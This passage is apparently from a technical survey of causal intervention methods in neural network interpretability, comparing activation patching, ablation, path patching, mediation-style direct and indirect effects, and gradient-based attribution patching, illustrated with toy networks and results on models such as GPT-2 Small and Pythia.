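The change from patching depends on how much the neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, while the change from ablation depends on the activation's absolute level on one of them. Neither change limits the size of the other. In the example network, A's activation is 2 in both contexts, so patching A from context 2 into context 1 changes nothing, while zeroing it lowers B from 2 to 0. If a neuron is silent on the receiver and active on the donor, zeroing it changes nothing, but patching it can have a large effect.

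Khemais ablates a component by editing its weights instead of its activation, and proves that the two procedures produce identical values everywhere in the network when only one component is ablated.

Khemais shows how far the two methods can diverge by constructing a case in which patching any one neuron flips the decision but ablating any one neuron does not. The smallest version has two neurons, each with a weight of 1 and an activation of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor. The score is the sum of the two activations, which is −1 on the receiver and 2 on the donor.

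| Change made on the receiver | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Negative |
| Patch either neuron | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Flips to positive |
| Zero either neuron | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Stays negative |

With a suitable bias, the same thing happens for any larger number of such neurons. It doesn't require negative activations, which gated neurons can have but ReLU neurons cannot. Two ReLU neurons that each have an activation of 0 on the receiver and 1.5 on the donor give the same pattern with a bias of −1. A researcher who only patched would correctly conclude that each neuron can control the decision, and one who only ablated would correctly conclude that neither is needed. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since each neuron alone carries enough contrast to change the outcome.

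Khemais also found the pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the network should use the displayed key as written or translate it first. Patching the output of the first feedforward block moved the score slightly past its value on the donor and flipped the model's answer in 85 percent of cases. After Khemais ablated the relevant directions in the same block's weights, the model still answered 57 percent of the receiver inputs correctly. The ablation did substantial harm, but the block was much less necessary than the patching result alone would suggest. The formulas assume that contributions add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. Normalisation and later nonlinear layers break both assumptions in a full transformer.

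When the target is not linear, the result also depends on which run the researcher patches into. Suppose the clean run is context 2, where A and U are both 2 and C outputs 1, and the corrupted run has a = 0 and u = 0.5, so C outputs 0. Writing A's corrupted value into the clean run lowers C from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Writing A's clean value into the corrupted run leaves C at ReLU(2 + 0.5 − 3) = 0, because U is too low in that run for A's clean value to raise C.

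In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how often this changes conclusions about attention heads. They ranked the heads by their effect in each direction. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed by a single word, but at 0.15 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium, where the prompts differed more. They prove that the discrepancy is limited by how far apart the two runs are and how sharply the later computation curves between them. These results are a good reason to patch from a closely matched input.

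### Yavuz's twelve neurons and the random-neuron control

The twelve neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B have a high level and almost no contrast. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz searched two layers for the neurons that, when zeroed, most reduced the margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the wrong one. Zeroing the twelve neurons cut the margin by 27 percent, whereas zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect.

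The group passed other tests too. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the ranking of all 4,095 subsets of the twelve by effect stayed nearly the same. On ten new questions, zeroing the same twelve neurons cut the margin by 24 percent. These results look like strong evidence that the neurons help the model pick the right capital.

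Yavuz then replaced their activations with the values they took on other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1 percent at most. This held whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, and whether Yavuz used a single question or an average over several. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by 0.12. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that this signal contained any information about Paris.

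The random-neuron control rules out the possibility that zeroing any twelve neurons would have done the same damage. It doesn't distinguish neurons that carry information about the question from neurons that supply a constant, because zeroing either kind can do far more damage than zeroing random neurons. Researchers make this problem worse by searching for neurons with large zero-ablation effects, because such a search favours neurons with high activations, whether or not those activations vary from one question to the next.

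A content-matched control can separate the two. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its value on an input that has the same format and wording but different content, here a question about another country. If the effect disappears, the neuron's contribution is common to both inputs. Yavuz recommends reporting this control alongside the random one.

Zeroing the twelve neurons still affects the answer, so the control undermines only the claim that they carry something specific to each question. It also doesn't show what the constant signal does. All the replacement values came from capital questions with the same two-option format, so a signal meaning "answer with a letter" would have been the same in all of them. One way to test for such a signal would be to replace the activations with values from ordinary prose.

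Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found the opposite pattern in the first feedforward block of GPT-2 Small. At the last token of factual prompts, they replaced the output of each attention and feedforward block, in one run with zero and in another with the block's output from a matched prompt. For the first feedforward block, the mean squared change in the model's margin was 2.3 times as large for the swap as for zero. Zero ablation ranked this block only ninth in importance out of 24. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the block's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th in the model's predictions.

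Guo and colleagues take a larger effect from swapping as a sign that a component carries content, and a larger effect from zeroing as a sign that later computation needs the component's output whatever its content. Li and Janson would count much of the swap's effect as spoofing, because the component now supplies information from the wrong prompt. The two interpretations are compatible, since false information can only affect later components that respond to it. Spoofing is therefore useful evidence for a researcher who wants to know what a neuron passes on, but a source of error for one who wants to know how well the network would do without the neuron.

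### States that no input produces

Any of these methods may put the network into a state that no actual input produces. Training shapes how the network behaves in the states that inputs do produce, so its behaviour in other states may reveal little about how it normally works.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual neurons will almost inevitably produce states outside the natural ones. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and one input puts the neurons at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the first neuron's value from the former input into the latter gives (r, r). Each neuron naturally takes the value r on some input, but the combination is about 1.4r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches, the same happens for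 any other shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes. Patching is therefore sure to stay within the natural states only if every combination of the neurons' individual values can occur, which is very unlikely in a transformer because its neurons are often correlated.

Leaving the natural states is sometimes harmless. Removing A in context 1 may lower C's pre-activation further than any input does, but C outputs 0 either way, so nothing after C changes. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless in cases like this, where it doesn't affect the later computation. They add that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. The same change would matter for a claim about C's pre-activation.

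The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention. They construct one with four numbers, h1 to h4, feeding into a layer of three ReLU neurons whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and the natural inputs of class B all score zero. The third neuron computes

ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

and outputs zero on every natural input of both classes. The researcher now takes the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score becomes 0.5 and the network switches to class A, just as the researcher expected. However, the whole of that score comes from the third neuron, which has no role in recognising class A. It became active because h4 is now negative, which never happens on a natural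 input. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered vector back among the natural class-A states, the score no longer became positive.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether an intervention activates neurons that are normally silent, and reporting how far it moves the network from its natural states. In experiments that train a method to find the direction in which a network stores a variable, they also added a penalty for producing states far from natural ones with the same intended value. On a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The penalty is of little use for overwriting one neuron with a given number, since there is no direction to learn. They also acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergences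 from harmless ones.

### How often hidden pathways mislead

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which of about 1.4 million interventions had produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway.

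On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from natural states was a poor warning sign that an intervention had worked for the wrong reason. Two standard distance measures did worse than chance in all four models, because the interventions that worked for the wrong reason were closer to natural states than the ones that worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen suggest that when a hidden pathway helps, a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to alter the model's decision.

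This weakens a common defence of interventions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, compared the shifts caused by its interventions in Gemma 3 with the natural variation of the model's activations. At two neighbouring token positions, the activations were equally close to their clean values before patching. Patching at the first restored 24 percent of the model's stated confidence, and patching at the second restored none. The comparison makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it cannot exclude a hidden pathway that only the first position activates.

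After the intervention, Liu and Chen's own test confines each later neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's margin disappears. The test worked well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was mostly unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

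In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions by ordinary methods such as patching depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a method that searches for an effective direction after the experimenters have excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. An optimiser can find unnatural shortcuts that a fixed replacement value would trigger only by accident.

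The low rate for ordinary patching is reassuring, but the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of the misleading successes when Liu and Chen ran it on planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range. They also intervened on the entire residual stream at a token position. A full patch there inserts a complete vector that the network produced on another input, whereas overwriting one neuron mixes values from two inputs. Changing a single neuron usually moves the stream much less, so the risk of a misleading success may be small, but these experiments don't measure it.

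### States that single patches never reach

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) make almost the opposite complaint, that patching one component at a time reaches too few states to distinguish between rival accounts of how a network works.

Target D shows the problem. It computes ReLU(2 + a − B), and B itself depends on A. When a researcher changes A's activation, B recomputes to 1.5a − 1, as long as a is at least 2/3. When the researcher changes B instead, A's activation stays at 2. Every such experiment ends up on one of two lines. Now imagine a second network in which D's pre-activation has the extra term

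(a − 2) × (B − 1.5a + 1).

The first factor is zero whenever a is 2, and the second is zero whenever B has recomputed normally. Patching A or B alone therefore gives identical results in the two networks. The results differ only if the researcher sets both neurons, for example to a = 1 and B = 2, which makes the extra term −1.5.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can remain hidden in this way when the connections are linear and the possible mechanisms are cubic polynomials. With two components, patching one at a time misses 30 percent of the dimensions of this class of mechanisms, and with five it misses 71 percent. Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 runs on three language models, every mechanism in the class had some effect on the results of single patches, though often a weak one. In 171 of the runs, patching both components together made the interaction predicted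 from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

Their remedy takes four measurements of the model's output: with neither component replaced, with each one replaced while the other stays at its normal value, and with both replaced. If the two effects simply add up, then

both − first only − second only + neither = 0.

They tried this on two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take part in indirect object identification. Replacing the earlier head typically changed the later head's effect by 2.6 percent, and the largest deviation within a run was typically 17 percent. A second experiment on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had set in advance, but the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, and they treat the overall result as exploratory. At least for these heads, an effect measured by a single patch mostly carried over to a changed context.

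Kadu and colleagues also recommend recording which states each experiment reached and using the same range of replacement values when comparing methods. In 105 of their 185 runs, unmatched ranges made joint patching look less informative than single patching about at least one mechanism. With matched ranges, this happened in only 9 runs.

Grant and colleagues want interventions to stay close to natural states, but the test that Kadu and colleagues propose requires combinations that may never occur on any input. This conflict matters less if the researcher measures D's output directly, because D's formula guarantees an output of 1 when a is 1 and B is 2, whether or not any input produces that combination. It matters more if the researcher measures the model's final answer many layers later, since every neuron in between may respond to the unnatural combination in a way that it never does on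 real text.

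## Direct, indirect and total effects

In the example network, target D = ReLU(2 + a − B) depends on A's activation, a, both directly and through B, which lowers D. When a researcher replaces A's activation, the measured effect on D depends on whether B responds to the change or stays at its normal value. In the calculations for D below, the replacement value is always zero.

### What each effect holds fixed

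The direct, indirect and total effects each equal the target's normal value minus its value in a changed run. They differ in how the researcher produces the changed run.

The total effect lets every later neuron respond:

1. Replace the source's activation.
2. Recompute everything after it, including the target.

The direct effect holds the neurons between source and target at their normal values:

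1. Run the network normally and record every neuron between source and target.
2. Replace the source's activation, but keep the neurons in between at their recorded values.
3. Recompute the target.

The indirect effect changes only the neurons in between:

1. Replace the source's activation, let the neurons in between respond, and record their new values.
2. Go back to the normal run, with the source at its normal activation, and write the recorded values into the neurons in between.
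3. Recompute the target.

For A and D, the only neuron in between is B.

| Run | a, as D receives it | B | D | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Indirect | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Removing A leaves D unchanged because the two parts cancel.

These definitions come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. The variables along the indirect routes are called mediators. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves lead to thrombosis. As with A and D, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, so the total effect could be close to zero even if the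 pill directly raises the risk.

Pearl distinguishes two ways of holding a mediator fixed. To measure a natural direct effect, the researcher keeps the mediator at its value in the reference run, as in the steps above. To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets it to a chosen value. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment then has no natural direct effect, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but it has a controlled direct effect if the researcher gives the patient a fixed dose of aspirin.

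### Path patching

Path patching is the general method for measuring an effect along chosen paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how attention heads in GPT-2 Small perform indirect object identification. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* to any set of paths through a network.

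The extended version gives each path its own copy of the value that the researcher wants to change. For A and D this means writing

D = ReLU(2 + a₁ − ReLU(1.5·a₂ − 1))

where a₁ is the copy that goes straight to D and a₂ is the copy that goes through B. Normally both are 2. Changing a₁ alone gives the direct effect, changing a₂ alone gives the indirect effect, and changing both gives the total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make copies of the network's input, but the same rewriting works from any neuron.

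The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At a single token position, a path can either pass through each attention or feedforward block or skip it, so the 24 blocks of GPT-2 Small allow about 17 million paths, even without dividing the blocks into heads and neurons. Researchers therefore test groups of paths, or use gradients to estimate path effects, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) do in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*.

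Wang and colleagues' original procedure starts with two ordinary runs, the first on the original prompt and the second on a prompt with different names. In a third run, on the original prompt, they replace the sending head's activation with its activation from the second run, freeze all other heads at their values from the first run, and record what the receiving component computes. In a final run they write only that value into the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the model's answer. Someone who wants to measure only the effect on the receiver, which could be a target neuron, can stop after the third run.

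The third run freezes the attention heads but recomputes the feedforward blocks and the normalisation, so a "direct" effect in this study can pass through thousands of feedforward neurons. That is reasonable for studying how heads influence one another, but it would be misleading as evidence that one neuron acts on another without intermediaries. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing between the two heads it tests, so it does not claim that they communicate directly. A report of a direct effect has to specify which components the researchers froze.

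If we freeze everything between two neurons, including the divisor Z, the direct effect on the target's pre-activation is the change in the source's activation times the virtual weight, divided by Z. With a replacement value of zero, this is exactly the source's contribution.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, as when a model predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". According to the account, induction heads in a later layer find the earlier occurrence with the help of one particular head in an earlier layer. In a two-layer model, they kept the original input on the paths named by the account and sent unrelated text along all other paths through the induction heads. The named paths explained only 28.2 percent of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error,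 so much of the influence took other routes. Adding several more groups of paths raised the figure to 73.5 percent.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test counts a set of paths as unimportant if their effects approximately cancel on the inputs tested. For example, replacing both a₁ and a₂ with zero leaves D at 2, so the claim that neither path matters would pass the test. Testing each path separately reveals effects of +2 and −2.

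### When the parts do not add up

For target D, the direct effect of +2 and the indirect effect of −2 add up to the total effect of 0 because D's pre-activation is never negative in the four runs, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and D behaves like a linear function. If the constant in D were 1 instead of 2, D would compute ReLU(1 + a − B).

| Run | Pre-activation of D | D | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
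| Normal | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 | |
| Total | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Indirect | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 | 3 | −2 |

The parts now add up to −1, but the total effect is still 0. The remaining +1 comes from an interaction, meaning the effect of changing one route depends on the state of the other. Removing A's direct input lowers D by 2, from 3 to 1, when B is at 0, but by only 1 when B is at 2, because the ReLU stops D at zero.

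Statisticians measure the interaction with the same combination of four runs that Kadu and colleagues used to check whether two effects add up:

interaction = normal − direct run − indirect run + total run

For the modified D, this is 1 − 0 − 3 + 1 = −1. The remainder is +1, the same number with the opposite sign, because the direct and indirect effects both start from the normal run and each includes the interaction. Adding them counts it twice, so

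total effect = direct effect + indirect effect − interaction.

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals either the direct or the indirect effect measured from the normal run, plus the other effect measured from the run in which the source has been replaced, with no remainder. In the modified D, the direct effect from the normal run is +1. With A at zero, D is 0 when B is at 2 and 1 when B is at 0, so the indirect effect from that run is 0 − 1 = −1. The total effect is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

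A common shortcut is to calculate the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. On the modified D, the shortcut gives 0 − 1 = −1, while changing B alone in the normal run gives −2. The subtraction correctly measures the indirect effect from the other starting point, but it hides the interaction because it always makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A researcher has to run all four cases to find out whether there is an interaction.

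In an extreme case, the direct and indirect effects are both zero but the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. In an untreated patient, adding the drug without the active protein does nothing, and neither does adding the active protein without the drug, but adding both cures the patient. In a treated patient, removing either one undoes the whole cure, so the direct and indirect effects measured from that starting point are each as large as the total.

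The terminology makes these starting points easy to confuse. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl later adopted the definition but called the effect "natural". Other statisticians use "natural" for an effect measured from the opposite starting point. Stating which run the effect is measured from is clearer than calling it "pure" or "natural".

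### The interaction inside activation patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this analysis to activation patching. Patching one attention head and letting everything after it respond measures the head's total effect on the model's output. They also describe the same experiment with the prompt as the source and the head as a mediator. Changing the prompt changes the head, but it also changes what reaches later layers through the residual stream without passing through the head. Under this description, patching the head measures an indirect effect of changing the prompt.

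The interaction explains why patching gives different results in the two directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

effect in the clean run = effect in the corrupted run + interaction.

In the earlier patching example with target C, these two effects were 1 and 0, so the interaction is 1. A affects C only when U is also high.

They measured the interaction for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, none repeated. The effects in the table are changes in the model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the role of each head.

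| Head | Role | Effect in corrupted run | Effect in clean run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

L5H5 depends on other components, like the drug that needs a protein. Later heads must use its signal about the repeated name, and they can't when the rest of the network is processing a prompt without a repeated name. L9H9 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it in the corrupted run recovers much of the right answer, but corrupting it in the clean run does little damage.

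L9H6 is close to a real example of target D. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found that its direct effect on the margin was positive and among the largest of any head. Its total effect in the clean run is negative, so the model does slightly better after the patch. The two studies patched the heads somewhat differently, but the sign probably changes because later heads more than compensate for the loss. Anyone who measured only the total effect would conclude that this head hinders the task.

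Neither direction of patching ranks the heads reliably. L9H9 drops from first to twelfth when the heads are ranked by their effect in the clean run. Ranking them by their effect in the corrupted run moves eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name out of the top 26, the size of the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified.

Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The remaining 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

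Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions rather than try to eliminate them. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who make the same case for medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. The argument is convincing when the question is whether one neuron affects another, because a large interaction means that the answer depends on the context. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. These tests can give false confidence, because in 99 of 129 such transformers the interaction was practically zero for every component tested.

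The figures for GPT-2 are averages over prompts, and they concern heads, not neurons. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the effect in the corrupted run varied across prompts by more than the size of its average. The results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. When it only swapped the two names, the interactions largely disappeared, and ranking heads by their effects in the clean run would have left all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. The table therefore shows what these heads typically do for one contrast between prompts, not what any of them did on a particular sentence.

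### Dependence is not transitive

Even if one neuron depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first may not depend on the third. In the example network, zeroing A lowers B from 2 to 0, so B depends on A. Setting B to 0 raises D from 2 to 4, so D depends on B. But zeroing A leaves D at 2, so D does not depend on A.

Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived by ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself is transitive. *Causes and Explanations* reports that David Lewis insisted it is, while Hall held that causation by production is transitive but causation by dependence, which is what interventions on neurons measure, is not.

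Mueller makes the stronger claim that dependence will usually not be transitive in neural networks. He relies on Joseph Halpern's conditions, which guarantee transitivity along a chain from A through B to C. In the simpler version, A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must go through B. Mueller considers both unlikely because many neurons influence B, so A alone rarely determines its value, and there are usually many paths from A to C that bypass B. He makes an exception for bottlenecks, such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer.

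This argument doesn't show how often transitivity fails. The simpler conditions are sufficient but not necessary for transitivity, so a chain that violates them may still be transitive. Halpern's other set of conditions is stricter about when transitivity fails, but it also requires A to determine B's value. A meets this requirement on a single input, because the other neurons in its layer have fixed values, so setting A's activation determines B exactly.

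The effects also cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen for D. If D gave A's activation a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, zeroing A would lower D from 2.2 to 2. D would then depend on A, though the total effect of 0.2 would be only about a tenth of the direct effect of 2.2. In a network with smooth activation functions, effects are almost never exactly zero. If any nonzero effect counts as dependence, almost every chain in such a network is therefore transitive, which is the opposite of Mueller's claim.

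Mueller anticipates this objection and replies that the same problem arises with effect sizes. A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output. This version is correct, and it is the one that matters in practice because researchers usually discard effects below some cut-off.

Even when no effects cancel, two strong links in a row may also not produce a strong combined effect. Suppose another neuron computes min(B, 1), so that it outputs 1 when B is 2. Zeroing B lowers this neuron's output to 0. Replacing A's activation with its average of 1.8 lowers B only to 1.7, which leaves the output at 1. The tests of the two links changed B by different amounts, and only the larger change affected the next neuron. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by testing the second link with the value that B takes when A changes.

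*Skill Path* (2024) proposes confirming that A affects C by checking the link from A to B, the link from B to C, and the whole path from A through B to C. Target D passes all three checks because the effect along the path through B is −2, but its output doesn't depend on A. Checking the whole path rules out mismatched changes like the one above, but only measuring the total effect can detect cancellation by another path.

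The chain of heads in GPT-2 Small shows that an effect can persist through several steps. Heads such as L5H5 help detect the repeated name, a second group uses their signal to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Patching L5H5 in the clean run changes the margin by 1.08. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated L8H6, a head in the second group, the effect of L5H5 fell by 0.50, as expected if much of its influence runs through L8H6. But Wang and colleagues found this chain by working backwards from the output and keeping heads with a large effect on the answer, so it is weak evidence about how often strong links have no effect further downstream. Nobody seems to have measured that for randomly chosen neurons. When a claim is about the two ends of a chain, it is safest to test the whole chain.

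### Tracing what drives an internal feature

If strong links can have little effect on the output, measuring only the output will miss some of them. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Earlier work had traced the circuit the model uses to continue numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit led into this feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it.

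Mueller repeated the search with the same method, but measured effects on the activation of the succession feature instead of the model's prediction. He found a chain of earlier features in which some in the first layer responded to particular numbers, some in the second to sequences of numbers in any order, and some in the third to increasing sequences. A second chain led from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers. Together, the chains suggest that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, although the original study had described it as covering ordered lists in general.

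The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts Mueller used more than how the model counts. Choosing an internal target can therefore reveal missing steps but also add irrelevant detail. The evidence is also limited because Mueller estimated the effects from gradients, with zero as the replacement value, and labelled the features by inspecting when they were active. The earlier features may also have affected the prediction, but too weakly to pass the original study's cut-off. The example is good evidence that the choice of target changes what researchers find, but weaker evidence that the chain from those features to the output is not transitive.

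### Which effect to report

Which effect to measure depends on the claim being tested. The total effect shows whether D's activation on this input depended on A, because it compares the normal run with what the network would have done if A's activation had been different. Someone who wants to prune or edit a neuron also needs the total effect, measured on the model's output. The direct effect shows whether D uses A's activation without any neuron in between. Testing whether A acts on D through B requires measuring the effect along that path, with A's direct input to D left at its normal value.

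Mueller recommends keeping some links that have little effect on the output when the aim is to understand how a network computes an intermediate result. These links should count only as evidence that one component directly affects the next. If a diagram has arrows from A to B and from B to D, a reader can't infer that A affects D, because each arrow describes only one step.

A total effect near zero can result from direct and indirect effects that cancel, so it is worth measuring them separately before concluding that two neurons are unconnected. In the original network, setting A to zero in context 1 changes D by +2 directly and by −2 through B, for a total effect of 0. Reporting all three values is more informative than saying that A has no effect on D, which is true only of the total effect.

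## Estimating effects with gradients

Measuring one neuron's effect takes one extra run of the network, but screening every neuron takes a separate run for each neuron at each token position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such combinations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients and intervene only on the neurons that look important.

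The gradient used here is the rate at which the target's value changes as the source's activation changes by a tiny amount. Software computes gradients in a backward pass, which starts at the target and works back through the network, giving the gradient for every earlier neuron at once. A single run with an intervention instead shows how one source affects every later target. Gradients are therefore most useful for finding which of millions of neurons affect a given target. A researcher who only wants to test one source and one target can simply intervene.

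### Attribution patching

Let t(s) be the target's value when the source has activation s and everything after the source responds. A first-order Taylor estimate replaces the curve t with its tangent line at the source's actual activation:

t(s') ≈ t(s) + (s' − s) × slope at s

The effect is t(s) − t(s'), so

estimated effect = (s − s') × slope at s

This estimate is called attribution patching. If the replacement values come from another input, two ordinary forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every neuron. Kramár and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their effects have the opposite sign.

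Target B computes ReLU(1.5a − 1), and its slope at a = 2 is 1.5. The estimated effect of setting A to zero is 2 × 1.5 = 3, but the true effect is 2, which is B's entire output. B reaches zero when a falls to 2/3 and stays at zero below that, while the tangent line continues down to −1. Replacing A's activation with its average of 1.8 gives an estimate of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is exact because B never reaches the bend in the ReLU.

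The table gives the results for all four targets when A is set to zero.

| Target | Slope with respect to A | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, either context | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| C, context 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, context 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D, either context | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| E, context 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

### Flat regions and cancellation

An overestimate does little harm if researchers check it. Kramár and colleagues rank neurons by estimated effect and then actually patch the top ones, which exposes any false positives. Underestimating a large effect is a bigger problem, because the neuron ranks too low to be patched. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of such false negatives in the Pythia models.

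One is a flat region of a nonlinear function. In context 1, A and U add up to 2.5, above E's cap of 2, so a tiny change in A doesn't change E and the slope is zero. Setting A to zero reduces the sum to 0.5, which lowers E by 1.5. In transformers this happens often in attention, where a head's weights on tokens are computed by comparing vectors called queries and keys. When nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change in a query may have almost no effect, while a large one can shift the weight to another token.

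Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two ordinary runs.

When the target is a neuron, one can similarly estimate the change in its pre-activation and then apply the activation function itself. For B, the pre-activation goes from 2 to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the effect is 2. For E, the sum falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and the effect is 1.5. Both results are exact because A affects these two sums linearly. For the source neuron, it helps to use the activation rather than the pre-activation, because the gradient then has one fewer nonlinear step to approximate. This choice makes no difference to a real intervention.

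The other cause is that direct and indirect effects cancel. Suppose D weighted A's activation by 1.5 instead of 1, so that it computed ReLU(2 + 1.5a − B). Setting A to zero would lower D from 3 to 2.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Estimated from gradients | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The gradient overestimates how far B falls, and this error alone hides the whole effect. When two large effects nearly cancel, a modest error in either can be larger than the net effect.

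Their repair, GradDrop, makes one backward pass for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the number of layers. In the example, blocking B's layer leaves the direct estimate of +3, so A no longer scores zero. However, the score has no sign, and it would also be high for the original D, on which A has no total effect. The score can therefore help choose which neurons to test, but it doesn't measure their effects. Kramár and colleagues call the version with both repairs AtP*.

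As evidence that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B for which GradDrop had helped most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as cancellation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect routes. The problem also tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts mostly removes it, and they then recommend plain attribution patching for neurons. Averaging doesn't show what a neuron did on one particular input, however.

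Even with both repairs, some important neurons may still have low estimates. To limit how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the neurons outside the top of the ranking:

1. Include each neuron in a subset with a fixed probability, patch the whole subset at once and record the effect.
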